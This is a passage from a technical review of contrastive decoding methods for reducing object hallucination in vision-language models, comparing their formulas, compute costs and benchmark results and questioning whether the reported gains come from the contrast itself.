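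The method relies on the correct answer depending on the image more than the other candidates do. For an ordinary yellow banana, the language prior also favors the correct answer, so "yellow" may remain very likely even when the image is noisy. Suppose the clean pass gives "yellow" 70% and "green" 25%, and the contrast pass gives them 85% and 10%. The method then puts "green" ahead, by 52% to 48%. The constraint prevents this when the clean pass is confident enough in "yellow" to leave "green" below the threshold, but here "green" is well above it.

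Noise must not push every answer in the same direction, which matters most for yes/no questions. If a model tends to answer "no" when it gets a noisy image, the contrast will favor "yes" on every question, whether or not the object is there. The reverse happens if the model tends to answer "yes". Either shift changes the yes-rate, and may change accuracy on POPE, without the model making any better use of the image.

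A model may also respond very differently to an uninformative image than to no image, as Meivar and colleagues found with plain gray images. Subtracting the scores a model produces when given a gray or noisy image could then remove its response to unusual images instead of its language prior.

When Chen and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on multiple-choice questions about objects, the contrast moved the model in the right direction on only 41.6% of them.

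### Cost and access

The method needs no training, but the model has to run twice for every token. The contrast pass can't reuse the clean pass's intermediate results, because the image tokens differ and every later token depends on them. Both passes use the same model, so the computation roughly doubles. In the original method for text, the second pass added little computation because the small model could be about a hundred times smaller than the large one. Running the two passes in parallel can reduce the delay, but not the total computation.

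Leng and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal compared with methods that retrain the model or use additional ones. Compared with retraining, that is fair for anyone who needs only a few answers. But a service that answers millions of questions has to do the extra computation for each one, whereas retraining is done only once.

The method also requires access to the logits. DAMO-NLP-SG's code replaces the sampling function in the widely used transformers library, and its instructions for LLaVA include changing the model's code to accept a second image. Only someone who runs the model themselves can make these changes. Closed services usually withhold the logits, so their users can submit a noisy image but can't combine the two sets of logits. Leng and colleagues tested the method on three open models, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, and reported gains of up to 5.8 points in POPE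 accuracy over direct sampling.

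## What other contrasts have been tried?

A noisy image isolates the language prior imperfectly, because large objects may stay recognizable and the model may react to the noise itself. Researchers have therefore tried other inputs for the contrast pass while keeping the subtraction.

Most of their methods fit one formula. Let *c*(*y*) be the logit of token *y* in the clean pass, *d*(*y*) its logit in the contrast pass, and αₜ the contrast strength at the *t*-th token of the reply:

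new logit of *y* = *c*(*y*) + αₜ · [*c*(*y*) − *d*(*y*)]

Visual contrastive decoding uses a noisy image in the contrast pass and fixes αₜ at 1 by default. The other methods differ in how they produce *d*(*y*) and set αₜ. Some use log-probabilities instead of logits, which gives the same result after softmax.

### Removing the image

The most direct way to measure a language prior is to give the model no image. The contrast pass then receives only the question and the reply so far, so no visual information can leak into it. It also takes less compute than a pass with a noisy image, because it has no image tokens to process. But the estimate of the prior will be poor if the model responds by writing that it can't see an image.

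Favero and colleagues had found that the image's influence on LLaVA's captions fades as the text grows. Their method, M3ID (multi-modal mutual information decoding), is meant to compensate for this. It treats the clean pass as a mixture of an ideal model that keeps using the image, with log-probabilities *i*(*y*), and the model without the image:

*c*(*y*) = γₜ · *i*(*y*) + (1 − γₜ) · *d*(*y*), where γₜ = *e*^(−λ*t*)

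The ideal model's share, γₜ, starts near 1 and shrinks with every token. Solving for *i*(*y*) gives the general formula above, with

αₜ = (1 − γₜ)/γₜ = *e*^(λ*t*) − 1

With λ at 0.02, the best value tested, αₜ is 0.22 at the tenth token, about 1 at the 35th and 6.4 at the 100th. By the 200th it is about 54, which would ruin ordinary phrases. After "peanut bu", for example, both passes give nearly all the probability to the same ending, and a huge αₜ would amplify tiny differences among the other tokens. M3ID therefore skips the contrast whenever the top token in the clean pass has a probability of at least 0.3, so in a long caption it intervenes rarely but very strongly.

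Favero and colleagues tested M3ID on an early version of LLaVA. The baseline sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which multiplies the gaps between logits by five and so comes close to greedy decoding, while M3ID always took the top token. On MSCOCO captions, CHAIR-S fell from 17.5% to 13.8% for the 7B model and from 18.5% to 13.2% for the 13B model. Contrasting with the same image-free pass at a strength that did not grow with *t* lowered it to 14.8% and 14.5%. The growing strength, the new part of the method, therefore accounts for only about one percentage point of the improvement.

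Too much growth made the 7B model's captions worse. Raising λ to 0.1 increased CHAIR-I from 5.8% to 7.2% and reduced the share of annotated objects mentioned from 55.0% to 45.5%. Favero and colleagues attribute this to the contrast penalizing objects that are correct but predictable. Once a caption has mentioned a dog on a leash, for instance, the model gives a person high probability even without the image, so the contrast can keep the caption from mentioning a man who is in the picture.

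On POPE, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 70.3% for the 7B model and from 63.8% to 77.5% for the 13B model, though another table in the paper swaps the two M3ID results. The share of questions the 13B model answered with yes fell from 83.7% to 61.8%. Together these figures imply that its yes-rate fell from 70% to 34% for absent objects and from 97.5% to 89% for present ones. Since the model had said yes far too often, almost any change that made it say no more often would have raised its accuracy.

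#### Adapting the strength to the prior

The position of a token is a crude guide to how much the prior matters there. Manevich and Tsarfaty (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models (LVLMs) via Language-Contrastive Decoding (LCD)*, also remove the image, but they set the strength by how confident the language model is:

αₜ = *a* / *H*ₜ

Here *a* is a constant and *H*ₜ is the entropy of the image-free distribution, a measure of its uncertainty. If two words each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.056, and the contrast is 12 times as strong. In the paper's example, the text so far is "An image of a man walking his" and the image shows a bear. The contrast against "dog" is strongest here because the language model gives that word a high probability.

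But a confident language model is often right, and the method counteracts its predictions just as strongly in those cases. It has to rely on the plausibility constraint to limit the resulting errors.

Manevich and Tsarfaty report POPE results as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of yes answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a yes). F1 improved over the sampling baseline in 11 of 12 comparisons across four models. InstructBLIP with the Vicuna language model gained the most, rising from 83.95 to 87.55 on the random split. LLaVA-1.5 barely changed, falling from 84.17 to 83.76 on the random split and rising from 81.34 to 81.62 on the adversarial split.

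For captions, the baseline was nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens and had worked better than plain sampling. CHAIR-S fell from 27.4% to 17.4% for the same InstructBLIP model and from 67.2% to 61.0% for LLaVA-1.5. Manevich and Tsarfaty suggest, but didn't test, that InstructBLIP improved more because its developers left the language model unchanged during training on images, which may have preserved a stronger prior.

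NoLan, by Ren and colleagues, is a more recent version of the idea. The simple variant, NoLan-Base, removes the image and keeps αₜ at 1. NoLan-Plus raises the strength when the image has changed the model's output only a little, because Ren and colleagues had found smaller changes on questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong:

αₜ = 0.8 · [1 + tanh(1/*D*ₜ)]

*D*ₜ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two passes, averaged over both directions. The tanh term lies between 0 and 1 here, so αₜ lies between 0.8 and 1.6.

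In practice the strength may vary much less. Ren and colleagues' average divergences give a *D*ₜ of 0.37 for wrong answers and 0.89 for right ones. Putting these into the formula gives strengths of 1.59 and 1.45, a difference of only about 10%. A fixed strength of 1.5 might therefore do as well as the adaptive rule. No value of αₜ can change the answer if the image has changed nothing, because *c*(*y*) − *d*(*y*) is then the same for every token.

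Ren and colleagues used direct sampling as their baseline. These are their accuracies for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE questions about MSCOCO images:

| | Random split | Adversarial split |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 83.3% | 79.0% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 87.7% | 80.9% |
| NoLan-Base | 86.7% | 83.2% |
| NoLan-Plus | 87.1% | 83.8% |

Removing the image worked better than adding noise to it on questions that target co-occurrence bias, and slightly worse on easy questions. But the choice of baseline matters a great deal. Yin and colleagues got 87.1% and 83.6% from the same model with plain greedy decoding, which almost exactly matches NoLan-Plus's scores.

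NoLan's apparent lead over M3ID, an average of 16.4 points for the 7B model, comes from a faulty comparison. The M3ID scores in Ren and colleagues' table match those that Favero and colleagues published for the older LLaVA, but the table labels them LLaVA-1.5. Visual debias decoding, which also compares outputs with and without the image, is a fairer comparison because it was tested under the same set-up. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, it averaged 85.49% on the three splits, while NoLan-Plus averaged 85.52%. With the 13B model, visual debias decoding averaged 85.8% and NoLan-Plus 87.0%.

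On MME's four hallucination subtasks, NoLan-Plus raised LLaVA-1.5's total from 565 to 660 out of 800, compared with 605 for visual contrastive decoding. InstructBLIP's total also rose with NoLan-Plus, but its counting score fell from 75 to 65.

### Replacing the image with another one

In *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use an ordinary photograph of something else in the contrast pass. Unlike static or a missing image, this is the kind of input the model was trained on. They argue that the prior comes from the language model, so it should stay the same whichever photograph is used.

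They also found that noise leaves too much of the original image intact. More than 30% of the image-related words in ordinary replies also appeared in replies to noisy images, compared with about 0.1% in replies to an unrelated photograph. Subtracting the noisy pass would penalize those words even when they are correct. The 30% may overstate how much image information survives the noise, since a model given static may name common objects and often be right by chance.

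The strength depends on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two passes, *J*ₜ, which is zero when the distributions are identical:

- If *J*ₜ is at most 0.0001, αₜ is 0.
- Otherwise, αₜ = 1 − log₁₀ *J*ₜ, limited to between 1 and 3.

As in NoLan-Plus, the contrast becomes stronger as the two passes grow more alike. A divergence of 0.1 gives a strength of 2, and one of 0.01 gives 3. When the passes are almost identical, Zhao and colleagues assume the next token belongs to grammar or a fixed phrase and leave it unchanged.

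For each test image, one method uses CLIP to find the least similar picture among 40,504 MSCOCO photographs. A random photograph worked about as well, which makes the method much easier to use.

An unrelated photograph has a drawback that an absent one doesn't. Take the two-answer case again, with *P* for the prior's log-odds, *E* for the evidence in the image and *k* for the weight the model gives it. If the other photograph supplies evidence *E*′, the contrast pass gives *P* + *kE*′, and the result is

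(1 + α)(*P* + *kE*) − α(*P* + *kE*′) = *P* + (1 + α)*kE* − α*kE*′

The last term subtracts the other photograph's evidence. Suppose the question is "Is there a fork in the image?" Most other photographs contain no fork, so their evidence favors "no", and subtracting it pushes the answer toward "yes" whether or not the user's image contains a fork.

The POPE results fit this prediction. Averaged over three datasets, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the adversarial split rose from 76.95% with sampling to 78.60%, while its F1 rose more, from 77.13 to 80.30. Those figures imply that the yes-rate rose from about 51% to 59%, and that object hallucination by the strict definition increased, with the model answering yes for about 30% of the absent objects instead of 24%.

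The results for captions are much better. With sampling and a limit of 512 tokens, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S fell from 54.6% to 43.8% and its CHAIR-I from 16.4% to 11.7%. The captions were only slightly shorter, at 103 words instead of 107, and mentioned more of the objects that were present (75.0%, up from 72.6%), so the improvement did not come simply from saying less. Visual contrastive decoding raised CHAIR-S to 59.8% in the same test.

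This is also one of the few methods with results on somewhat newer models. It lowered CHAIR-S by almost 11 points on LLaVA-1.5, but only from 41.2% to 39.4% on Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL improved by 4.2 and 3.2 points. The benefit seems smaller in better models, though three newer models are too few to establish a trend.

#### Training a misleading image

In *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) train an input to bring out a model's errors instead of guessing which input will. They object that noise doesn't depend on the image or the question, so the errors it causes may differ from those the model makes on clear images.

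Their method starts from preference data in which the worse response of each pair contains a hallucination. It makes two copies of the model's connector:

1. The negative copy learns to make the hallucinated responses more probable.
2. The positive copy learns to make the good responses more probable.
3. When the model answers a question, the clean pass uses the positive copy and the contrast pass uses the negative one.

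Both copies receive the real image, but the negative copy turns it into visual tokens that tend to produce the kinds of errors found in the training data. Subtraction then works against those errors, using the same α at every token.

Chen, Yan and colleagues also wanted to avoid a side effect of direct preference optimization (DPO), the usual way to train on such pairs. DPO widens the gap between good and bad responses, but it can make both less probable and weaken the model at other tasks. For LLaVA-1.5 with human-corrected preference data, they report these results:

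| | MMMU, college-level questions | HallusionBench | Hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.6% | 39.2% | 70% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 33.1% | 39.0% | 72% |
| DPO | 33.6% | 38.1% | 65% |
| Negative copy only | 34.7% | 40.4% | 70% |

The learned contrast avoided the loss of general ability. The evidence that it reduces hallucination as much as DPO does is weaker, because the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench did not change. Training both copies lowered that rate by only one point. The method takes the most probable token at each step, so random sampling does not affect its own scores.

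Most of the benefit came from the hallucinated responses. Training only on the good ones gave a marginal improvement, perhaps because the model had already learned from similar responses during instruction tuning.

### Disturbing the instruction

The contrast pass can also keep the image but use a misleading instruction. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) adds a sentence such as "You are a confused object detector" before the question. This is simpler than choosing an amount of noise, and it targets a different part of some models. InstructBLIP's connector uses the instruction to select which features to extract from the image, so a bad instruction can affect what reaches the language model. LLaVA's connector does not use the instruction.

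With the added sentence, InstructBLIP hallucinated more objects that are common in MSCOCO and more that often appear with dining tables. Encouraging sentences also increased hallucination, though less than discouraging ones, so the effect may come partly from the prompt being unusual and not only from its meaning.

Wang and colleagues write the rule as *c*(*y*) − λ*d*(*y*), without the factor of 1 + α. For λ below 1, this equals

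(1 − λ) · {*c*(*y*) + α[*c*(*y*) − *d*(*y*)]}, with α = λ/(1 − λ)

The ranking of the tokens is therefore the same as in the general formula. The factor in front shrinks the gaps between logits, so sampling becomes more random. For example, with λ at 0.5, α is 1 and the gaps are half as large. The method also uses the plausibility constraint, which limits the damage from this randomness.

The alternative contrast raised InstructBLIP's accuracy on POPE questions about MSCOCO images from 80.7% with sampling to 86.4% on the random split, and from 75.8% to 80.9% on the adversarial split. Visual contrastive decoding reached 84.5% and 79.6% on the same splits. On MME's hallucination subtasks, the alternative contrast raised the model's total score from 338 to 427, compared with 367 for visual contrastive decoding.

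Later tests were less favorable. Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared several methods under greedy decoding and sampling in *Self-Introspective Decoding*. With greedy decoding, disturbing the instruction lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 88.8% to 88.0% on the random split and raised it from 79.1% to 80.2% on the adversarial split. They also found that models often refuse a misleading instruction when asked to describe an image. Subtracting a refusal mainly penalizes the refusal's words, which gives the model little information about the picture. In a 2026 test by Chen and colleagues, the contrast favored the correct object on 93.6% of questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B but on only 5.6% with InstructBLIP-13B.

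Wang and colleagues also combined their method with visual contrastive decoding. They applied the noise contrast once with the normal instruction and once with the disturbed one, then contrasted the two results. The combination improved scores on several MME subtasks, including color and text recognition, but it requires four forward passes per token.

### Removing image tokens inside the model

Huo and colleagues argue that a contrast pass should include information about the scene but not the object in question. If the input shows a kitchen but not what is on the counter, the model will tend to hallucinate objects that usually go there, and those are the errors the subtraction should target. Noise over the whole image can hide the kitchen too, and the model's guesses may then be unrelated to it.

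Their method, self-introspective decoding (SID), uses the model's own attention to decide what to hide. For each new token of the reply, it works as follows in LLaVA-1.5:

1. Run the first three layers with the whole image.
2. Score each image token by the attention that the latest text token pays to it, averaged over all attention heads.
3. Keep only the 10% of image tokens with the lowest scores and run the remaining layers.
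4. Use the resulting logits as *d*(*y*), with the same α for every token.

For a question about a cup in the foreground, the surviving tokens come mainly from the background. Yes/no accuracy with only these low-scoring tokens was close to 50%, so they seem to contain little information about the queried object. Some information about the scene remains because the first layers have already processed the full image.

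Removing every image token after the first layer gave a worse contrast, because the guesses no longer related to the scene. Removing image tokens in late layers changed almost nothing, since the model had already used them.

Huo and colleagues report these results for LLaVA-1.5. The POPE figures are averages over three datasets, and the captions have a limit of 512 tokens:

| | POPE, random | POPE, adversarial | CHAIR-S |
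|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 84.8% | 76.0% | 51.3% |
| Sampling with SID | 88.9% | 82.5% | 45.0% |
| Greedy decoding | 88.8% | 79.1% | 49.6% |
| Greedy decoding with visual contrastive decoding | 87.0% | 78.1% | 46.8% |
| Greedy decoding with SID | 89.5% | 83.2% | 44.2% |

SID's gain on the random split shrinks from 4.1 points over sampling to 0.7 over greedy decoding. On the adversarial split, it still gains 4.1 points over greedy decoding, as expected if its contrast pass brings out the objects that usually appear in a scene. SID also depends less on the plausibility constraint. On MSCOCO questions with sampling but without the constraint, SID still beat plain sampling on both splits, while contrasting with noise or disturbed instructions did worse than plain sampling.

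These are the developers' own results. In Chen and colleagues' multiple-choice test, SID's contrast favored the correct object on 74.7% of questions, less often than disturbed instructions did with the same model. *CRoPS* (2026) points out that SID, unlike M3ID, uses a fixed contrast strength.

The AvisC method also alters visual tokens according to attention. In the same test, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 83.1% of the questions correctly with AvisC, 81.5% with SID and 71.1% with ordinary sampling.

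### Contrasting layers and strengthening the clean pass

DoLa, developed for text-only models, contrasts the predictions of a model's final layer with those of an earlier layer, so it doesn't need a damaged input. The idea is that later layers add factual knowledge, so a token that gains probability between the two is more likely to be right. This comparison doesn't isolate the image's effect on the prediction. In Huo and colleagues' tests with greedy decoding, DoLa lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 49.6% to 47.1%. It raised adversarial POPE accuracy from 79.1% to 80.4%, but accuracy on POPE's random split fell by about a point.

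Other methods improve the pass that the contrast favors. HALC, from 2024, compares views of the image that include different amounts of the scene around an object and looks for the one that best supports the next word. Image-biased decoding increases the model's attention to the image in one pass and contrasts that pass with the ordinary one. Zhao and colleagues tested image-biased decoding with sampling. On POPE's random split, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 83.5% to 85.4%, but InstructBLIP's fell from 80.5% to 74.8%. On long captions, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S worsened from 54.6% to 57.6%.

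Huo and colleagues compared the two strategies more directly by reversing SID. They kept the image tokens with the highest attention scores, and added the resulting logits instead of subtracting those from the low-scoring tokens. These are the POPE accuracies for LLaVA-1.5:

| | Random, sampling | Adversarial, sampling | Random, greedy | Adversarial, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 84.7% | 78.7% | 88.8% | 79.1% |
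| Adding a focused pass | 88.9% | 79.4% | 89.1% | 80.1% |
| Subtracting with SID | 88.8% | 82.6% | 89.3% | 83.3% |

The two strategies did equally well on the random split, but subtraction scored about 3 points higher on the adversarial split. A focused pass may still contain the co-occurrence bias, because it makes the model attend to what it already treats as relevant. Subtracting a pass that contains mostly the bias can counteract that bias directly.

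### Cost and choice of baseline

The time a second pass adds depends on the method and hardware. On POPE's adversarial questions, Huo and colleagues measured 494 seconds for LLaVA-1.5 with ordinary decoding, 904 with visual contrastive decoding, 974 with disturbed instructions and 668 with SID. SID is faster than the other two contrastive methods because most layers of its contrast pass process only a tenth of the image tokens.

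Zhao and colleagues report that processing a second full image takes only 10% more time when the two passes run together as a batch. The increase is this small when the processor has spare capacity, as it often does with a single user. A busy service already fills its batches with other users' requests, so a second pass would come closer to doubling its processing time.

| Method | Contrast pass | Extra cost | Authors' baseline |
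|---|---|---|---|
| M3ID | no image | second pass without image tokens | sampling at temperature 0.2 |
| Language-contrastive decoding | no image | second pass without image tokens | sampling; nucleus sampling for captions |
| NoLan | no image | second pass without image tokens | direct sampling |
| Cross-image contrastive decoding | unrelated photograph | second full pass; 10% more time if batched | sampling |
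| Decoupling contrastive decoding | visual tokens from a connector trained on hallucinations | second full pass, plus training | original model and DPO; the method itself is greedy |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | misleading instruction | second full pass; 97% more time | sampling |
| SID | 10% of image tokens after the early layers | partial second pass; 35% more time | sampling and greedy |

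## Do the reported gains come from the contrast?

Most developers of contrastive methods have compared them with random sampling. A method may beat that baseline because the contrast helps the model use the image. But scores could also rise without that improvement if the method shifts how often the model answers "yes" in a direction that suits the benchmark, or if its plausibility constraint keeps the model from sampling unlikely answers.

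### The original results

Leng and colleagues tested three models on POPE questions about images from MSCOCO, A-OKVQA and GQA. Visual contrastive decoding beat direct sampling in all 27 comparisons. For LLaVA-1.5 on MSCOCO's random split, accuracy rose from 83.29% to 87.73%. Recall rose from 72.80% to 83.28%, while precision slipped from 92.13% to 91.42%. Accuracy and recall together determine how often a model said yes to absent objects, which the paper doesn't list. These are the MSCOCO results, with direct sampling before each arrow and visual contrastive decoding after it:

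| Model and split | Accuracy | Yes to present objects | Yes to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 83.3% → 87.7% | 72.8% → 83.3% | 6.2% → 7.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | 79.0% → 80.9% | 72.8% → 83.3% | 14.8% → 21.5% |
| Qwen-VL, random | 84.7% → 88.6% | 72.8% → 81.9% | 3.4% → 4.7% |
| Qwen-VL, adversarial | 82.3% → 84.3% | 72.6% → 82.1% | 8.1% → 13.5% |
| InstructBLIP, random | 80.7% → 84.5% | 79.2% → 79.3% | 17.8% → 10.3% |
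| InstructBLIP, adversarial | 75.8% → 79.6% | 79.0% → 79.4% | 27.4% → 20.3% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL gained accuracy because they missed fewer of the objects that were present. They also answered yes for more absent objects, so object hallucination in the strict sense got worse. InstructBLIP instead answered yes for far fewer absent objects and about the same number of present ones.

On MME's four hallucination subtasks, the total rose by 67 points for InstructBLIP, 39 for LLaVA-1.5 and 9 for Qwen-VL. The baseline totals had standard deviations of 31 to 40 points over five runs, so Qwen-VL's gain could easily be due to chance. LLaVA-1.5's total on all ten perception subtasks rose from 1,279 to 1,364, while its total on the four reasoning subtasks stayed at 353.

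Leng and colleagues also had GPT-4V grade longer answers to 60 questions from LLaVA-Bench on a ten-point scale. With contrastive decoding, the average accuracy grade rose from 3.23 to 4.15 for LLaVA-1.5, from 3.84 to 4.23 for InstructBLIP and from 4.76 to 6.69 for Qwen-VL. Grades for detail rose too. GPT-4V graded both answers together, and in the published example the contrastive answer comes first. If the order never changed, a bias toward the first answer could have contributed to the gains.

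The most informative results are in the paper's supplement, which repeats the test of LLaVA-1.5 on MSCOCO's random split with other ways of choosing the answer:

| Way of choosing | Without contrast | With contrast | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 tokens, temperature 1.5 | 79.3% | 87.0% | 7.7 |
| Top 50 tokens | 83.0% | 87.5% | 4.5 |
| Nucleus sampling | 84.9% | 87.8% | 2.9 |
| Top 50 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 85.2% | 87.9% | 2.8 |
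| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 88.5% | 1.4 |

The gain shrinks as the baseline becomes less random. Accuracy with the contrast varies by only 1.5 points across the table, while accuracy without it varies by almost 8. So greedy decoding also provides most of the reported 4.4-point gain over direct sampling, without a second pass.

Leng and colleagues' results with greedy decoding don't support their conclusion that visual contrastive decoding consistently reduces hallucination however the model chooses its answers. With the method, precision fell from 97.33% to 91.78%, and recall rose from 76.29% to 84.56%. On 1,500 questions about absent objects and 1,500 about present ones, that corresponds to a rise in invented objects from about 31 to 114 and a fall in missed objects from about 356 to 232.

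### A push toward yes

Yin and colleagues compared visual contrastive decoding with greedy decoding in 18 tests, covering two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, three image sources and three splits. Visual contrastive decoding beat greedy decoding in four of them, all on MSCOCO's random and popular splits. It lowered the 7B model's average accuracy over its nine tests from 84.8% to 83.3%.

The change in accuracy depends on how often the model answers yes without the contrast. On MSCOCO's random split, the 7B model's yes-rate was only 39.2%. The contrast raised it to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On GQA's adversarial split, where the yes-rate was already 54%, the contrast raised it to 63.3% and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

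The shift comes from the contrast pass. When Yin and colleagues gave the model only the noisy images from the MSCOCO random split, its yes-rate was 28.2% and its accuracy was 76.7%. It therefore said yes to 55% of the objects that were present, down from 76% with clean images, and to 1.5% of those that were absent, down from 2.1%. Noise made the model overlook objects rather than invent them, but the method depends on the model inventing them in the contrast pass. Leng and colleagues had found more invented objects in descriptions of noisy images, so the effect of noise may depend on whether the model is writing freely or answering yes-or-no questions.

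An invented example shows how a contrast pass that leans toward no produces more yes answers. Suppose the clean pass gives "yes" 40% and "no" 60%, and the noisy image lowers "yes" to 15% and raises "no" to 85%. With α at 1, the rule squares each clean probability and divides it by the noisy one:

- yes: 0.40² / 0.15 = 1.07
- no: 0.60² / 0.85 = 0.42

After normalization, "yes" has a probability of 72%, so greedy decoding switches from "no" to "yes". The constraint doesn't prevent this, because the clean pass gave "yes" 40%, far more than a tenth of the 60% it gave "no". The switch corrects a miss if the object is there and creates a hallucination if it isn't. The contrast raises the log-odds of "yes" by 1.33 here, which is enough to reverse any "no" for which the clean pass gave "yes" more than 21%.

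To show that a higher score needs no better use of the image, Yin and colleagues compared the method with two deliberately crude alternatives. One is the rule that turns close calls into yes. The other adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on MSCOCO questions, followed by the share of absent objects to which it said yes:

| | Random split | Adversarial split |
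|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% / 2.1% | 83.6% / 9.0% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6% / 7.8% | 81.9% / 21.2% |
| Close calls become yes | 89.6% / 4.6% | 83.6% / 16.5% |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6% / 2.6% | 83.7% / 10.3% |

The crude rule beat the contrast on both splits. On GQA's adversarial split, where the model already answered yes too often, both methods lowered accuracy, and the rule lowered it more, to 76.4%.

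Two methods can get similar scores in different ways, so this comparison alone can't show where the contrast's gain comes from. The individual answers are better evidence. On every dataset, the contrast changed far more answers from no to yes than from yes to no.

The contrast does more than shift answers toward yes, though. On A-OKVQA's random split, the crude rule and the contrast gave the 7B model nearly the same yes-rate, 51.3% and 52.0%, but accuracy was 89.0% with the rule and 86.8% with the contrast. The rule changes only answers the model was unsure about, while the contrast apparently also overturned some that were confident and correct.

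Two other groups got similar results. *Enhancing Visual Reliance in Text Generation* (2025) reports that visual contrastive decoding lowered accuracy on MSCOCO questions from 85.5% to 83.6%. Recall rose by six points, but the model also said yes to 21% of questions about absent objects, up from 11%. *BTS* (2026) counts the answers that changed for LLaVA-1.5-13B on 2,400 questions per split. Compared with greedy decoding, contrasting with a noisy image corrected 24 wrong answers on the random split but made 76 correct answers wrong. On the adversarial split, it corrected 49 and made 96 wrong.

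### The constraint without the contrast

Yin and colleagues' second explanation for the gains is the plausibility constraint, which Leng and colleagues had added only as a safeguard. In the question about the cell phone, the 8.8% probability of "yes" is just under a tenth of the 91.2% for "no". The constraint therefore discards "yes", so the model can no longer pick it by chance and answers "no" every time, even without the contrast.

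This helps because sampling sometimes picks a less likely answer over the model's preferred one. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer 80% probability on a set of yes-or-no questions, and that answer is right 80% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the preferred answer, so it scores 80%. Sampling picks the preferred answer 80% of the time and the other answer 20% of the time. Its expected score is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) proves that greedy decoding is the best choice under a more general condition. In its POPE tests, greedy decoding beat nucleus sampling on all four models, by as much as 16.2 points for MiniGPT-4.

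Yin and colleagues measured the constraint's effect by sampling with the constraint but without a contrast pass. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MSCOCO, again with accuracy first and the share of absent objects that got a yes second:

| | Random split | Adversarial split |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 83.6% / 6.2% | 80.2% / 13.0% |
| Sampling with the constraint | 85.4% / 4.4% | 81.8% / 11.5% |
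| Sampling with the constraint and contrast | 87.8% / 8.6% | 81.1% / 21.8% |
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% / 2.1% | 83.6% / 9.0% |

The constraint reduced hallucination on both splits, but adding the contrast raised it above its original level. On the random split, the constraint supplied 1.8 of the 4.2 points gained under sampling, so Yin and colleagues overstate its effect there when they say it accounts for nearly all of the gains. Much of the rest could come from the yes-rate, which was 39.8% with the constraint alone and 46.4% with the contrast added. On A-OKVQA, the constraint alone matched or beat the full method on all three splits.

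The constraint only partly turns sampling into greedy decoding. With β at 0.1, it removes the less likely answer only when the other is more than ten times as probable. The model still samples its answer to the remaining questions, which is why the constraint alone scored 85.4% and greedy decoding 87.1%.

The subtraction alone can also make sampling less random. If the contrast pass gave "yes" and "no" equal logits, the rule with α at 1 would double the gap between them in the clean pass, as a temperature of 0.5 does. An answer with 80% probability would rise to 94%. Even a contrast pass that gives no information about the answer could therefore improve on direct sampling. A fair test would include sampling at a lower temperature, which the comparison by Yin and colleagues lacks.

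On MME, the constraint explains the improvement well. Yin and colleagues almost exactly reproduced the original LLaVA-1.5 scores on the perception subtasks, getting 1,282 with direct sampling and 1,362 with visual contrastive decoding. But the constraint without the contrast scored 1,392, and greedy decoding scored 1,475. Adding the contrast to greedy decoding lowered its score to 1,390.

Results from Leng and colleagues support this. Without the constraint (β = 0), their method scored 1,299 on these subtasks, close to the 1,279 of direct sampling. It scored 1,341 with β at 0.1 and 1,474 with β at 0.5. At 0.5, the constraint is so strict that it leaves little room for sampling, and the method scores about as well as greedy decoding.

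### Does the contrast single out false answers?

The experiments so far compare final scores, but Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined the correction on each question in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding on 9,000 POPE questions about MSCOCO images. The model answered yes 3,710 times, and 257 of those answers were false. For each yes, they measured how far the contrast moved the log-odds of "yes" against "no". A method that reduces hallucination should push the false answers toward no and leave the correct ones alone.

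Their main measure is an AUC, the probability that the contrast pushes a randomly chosen false yes further toward no, or less far toward yes, than a randomly chosen correct yes. It is 0.5 if the contrast treats both kinds of yes alike.

| Contrast pass | AUC | Average shift, false yes | Average shift, correct yes | False yes pushed further toward yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy image | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
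| Misleading instruction | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| Low-attention image tokens (SID) | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

For the noisy image, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.55, so the result is consistent with no selectivity. Bendre and colleagues checked that their test could detect selectivity. They built an artificial correction from a probe that estimated whether the object was in the image, and its AUC was 0.885. When they mixed small amounts of useful correction into the real shift, the test detected a component of 0.15 log-odds, about 1/24 of the shift's average size.

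A further control replaced the contrast with a constant added to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. Greedy decoding scored 85.49%, visual contrastive decoding 85.04%, and the best constant 86.86%. The constant is the same for every image, so it can only correct the model's general reluctance to say yes.

Bendre and colleagues chose the best constant using the answers to the test questions, which gives it an unfair advantage. A second constant, the average of the contrast's own shifts (+1.23), avoids this problem. Replacing the individual shifts with this average improved accuracy by 1.4 points, to 86.48%. The same replacement raised accuracy from 85.89% to 86.43% for SID and lowered it by 0.11 points for the misleading instruction.

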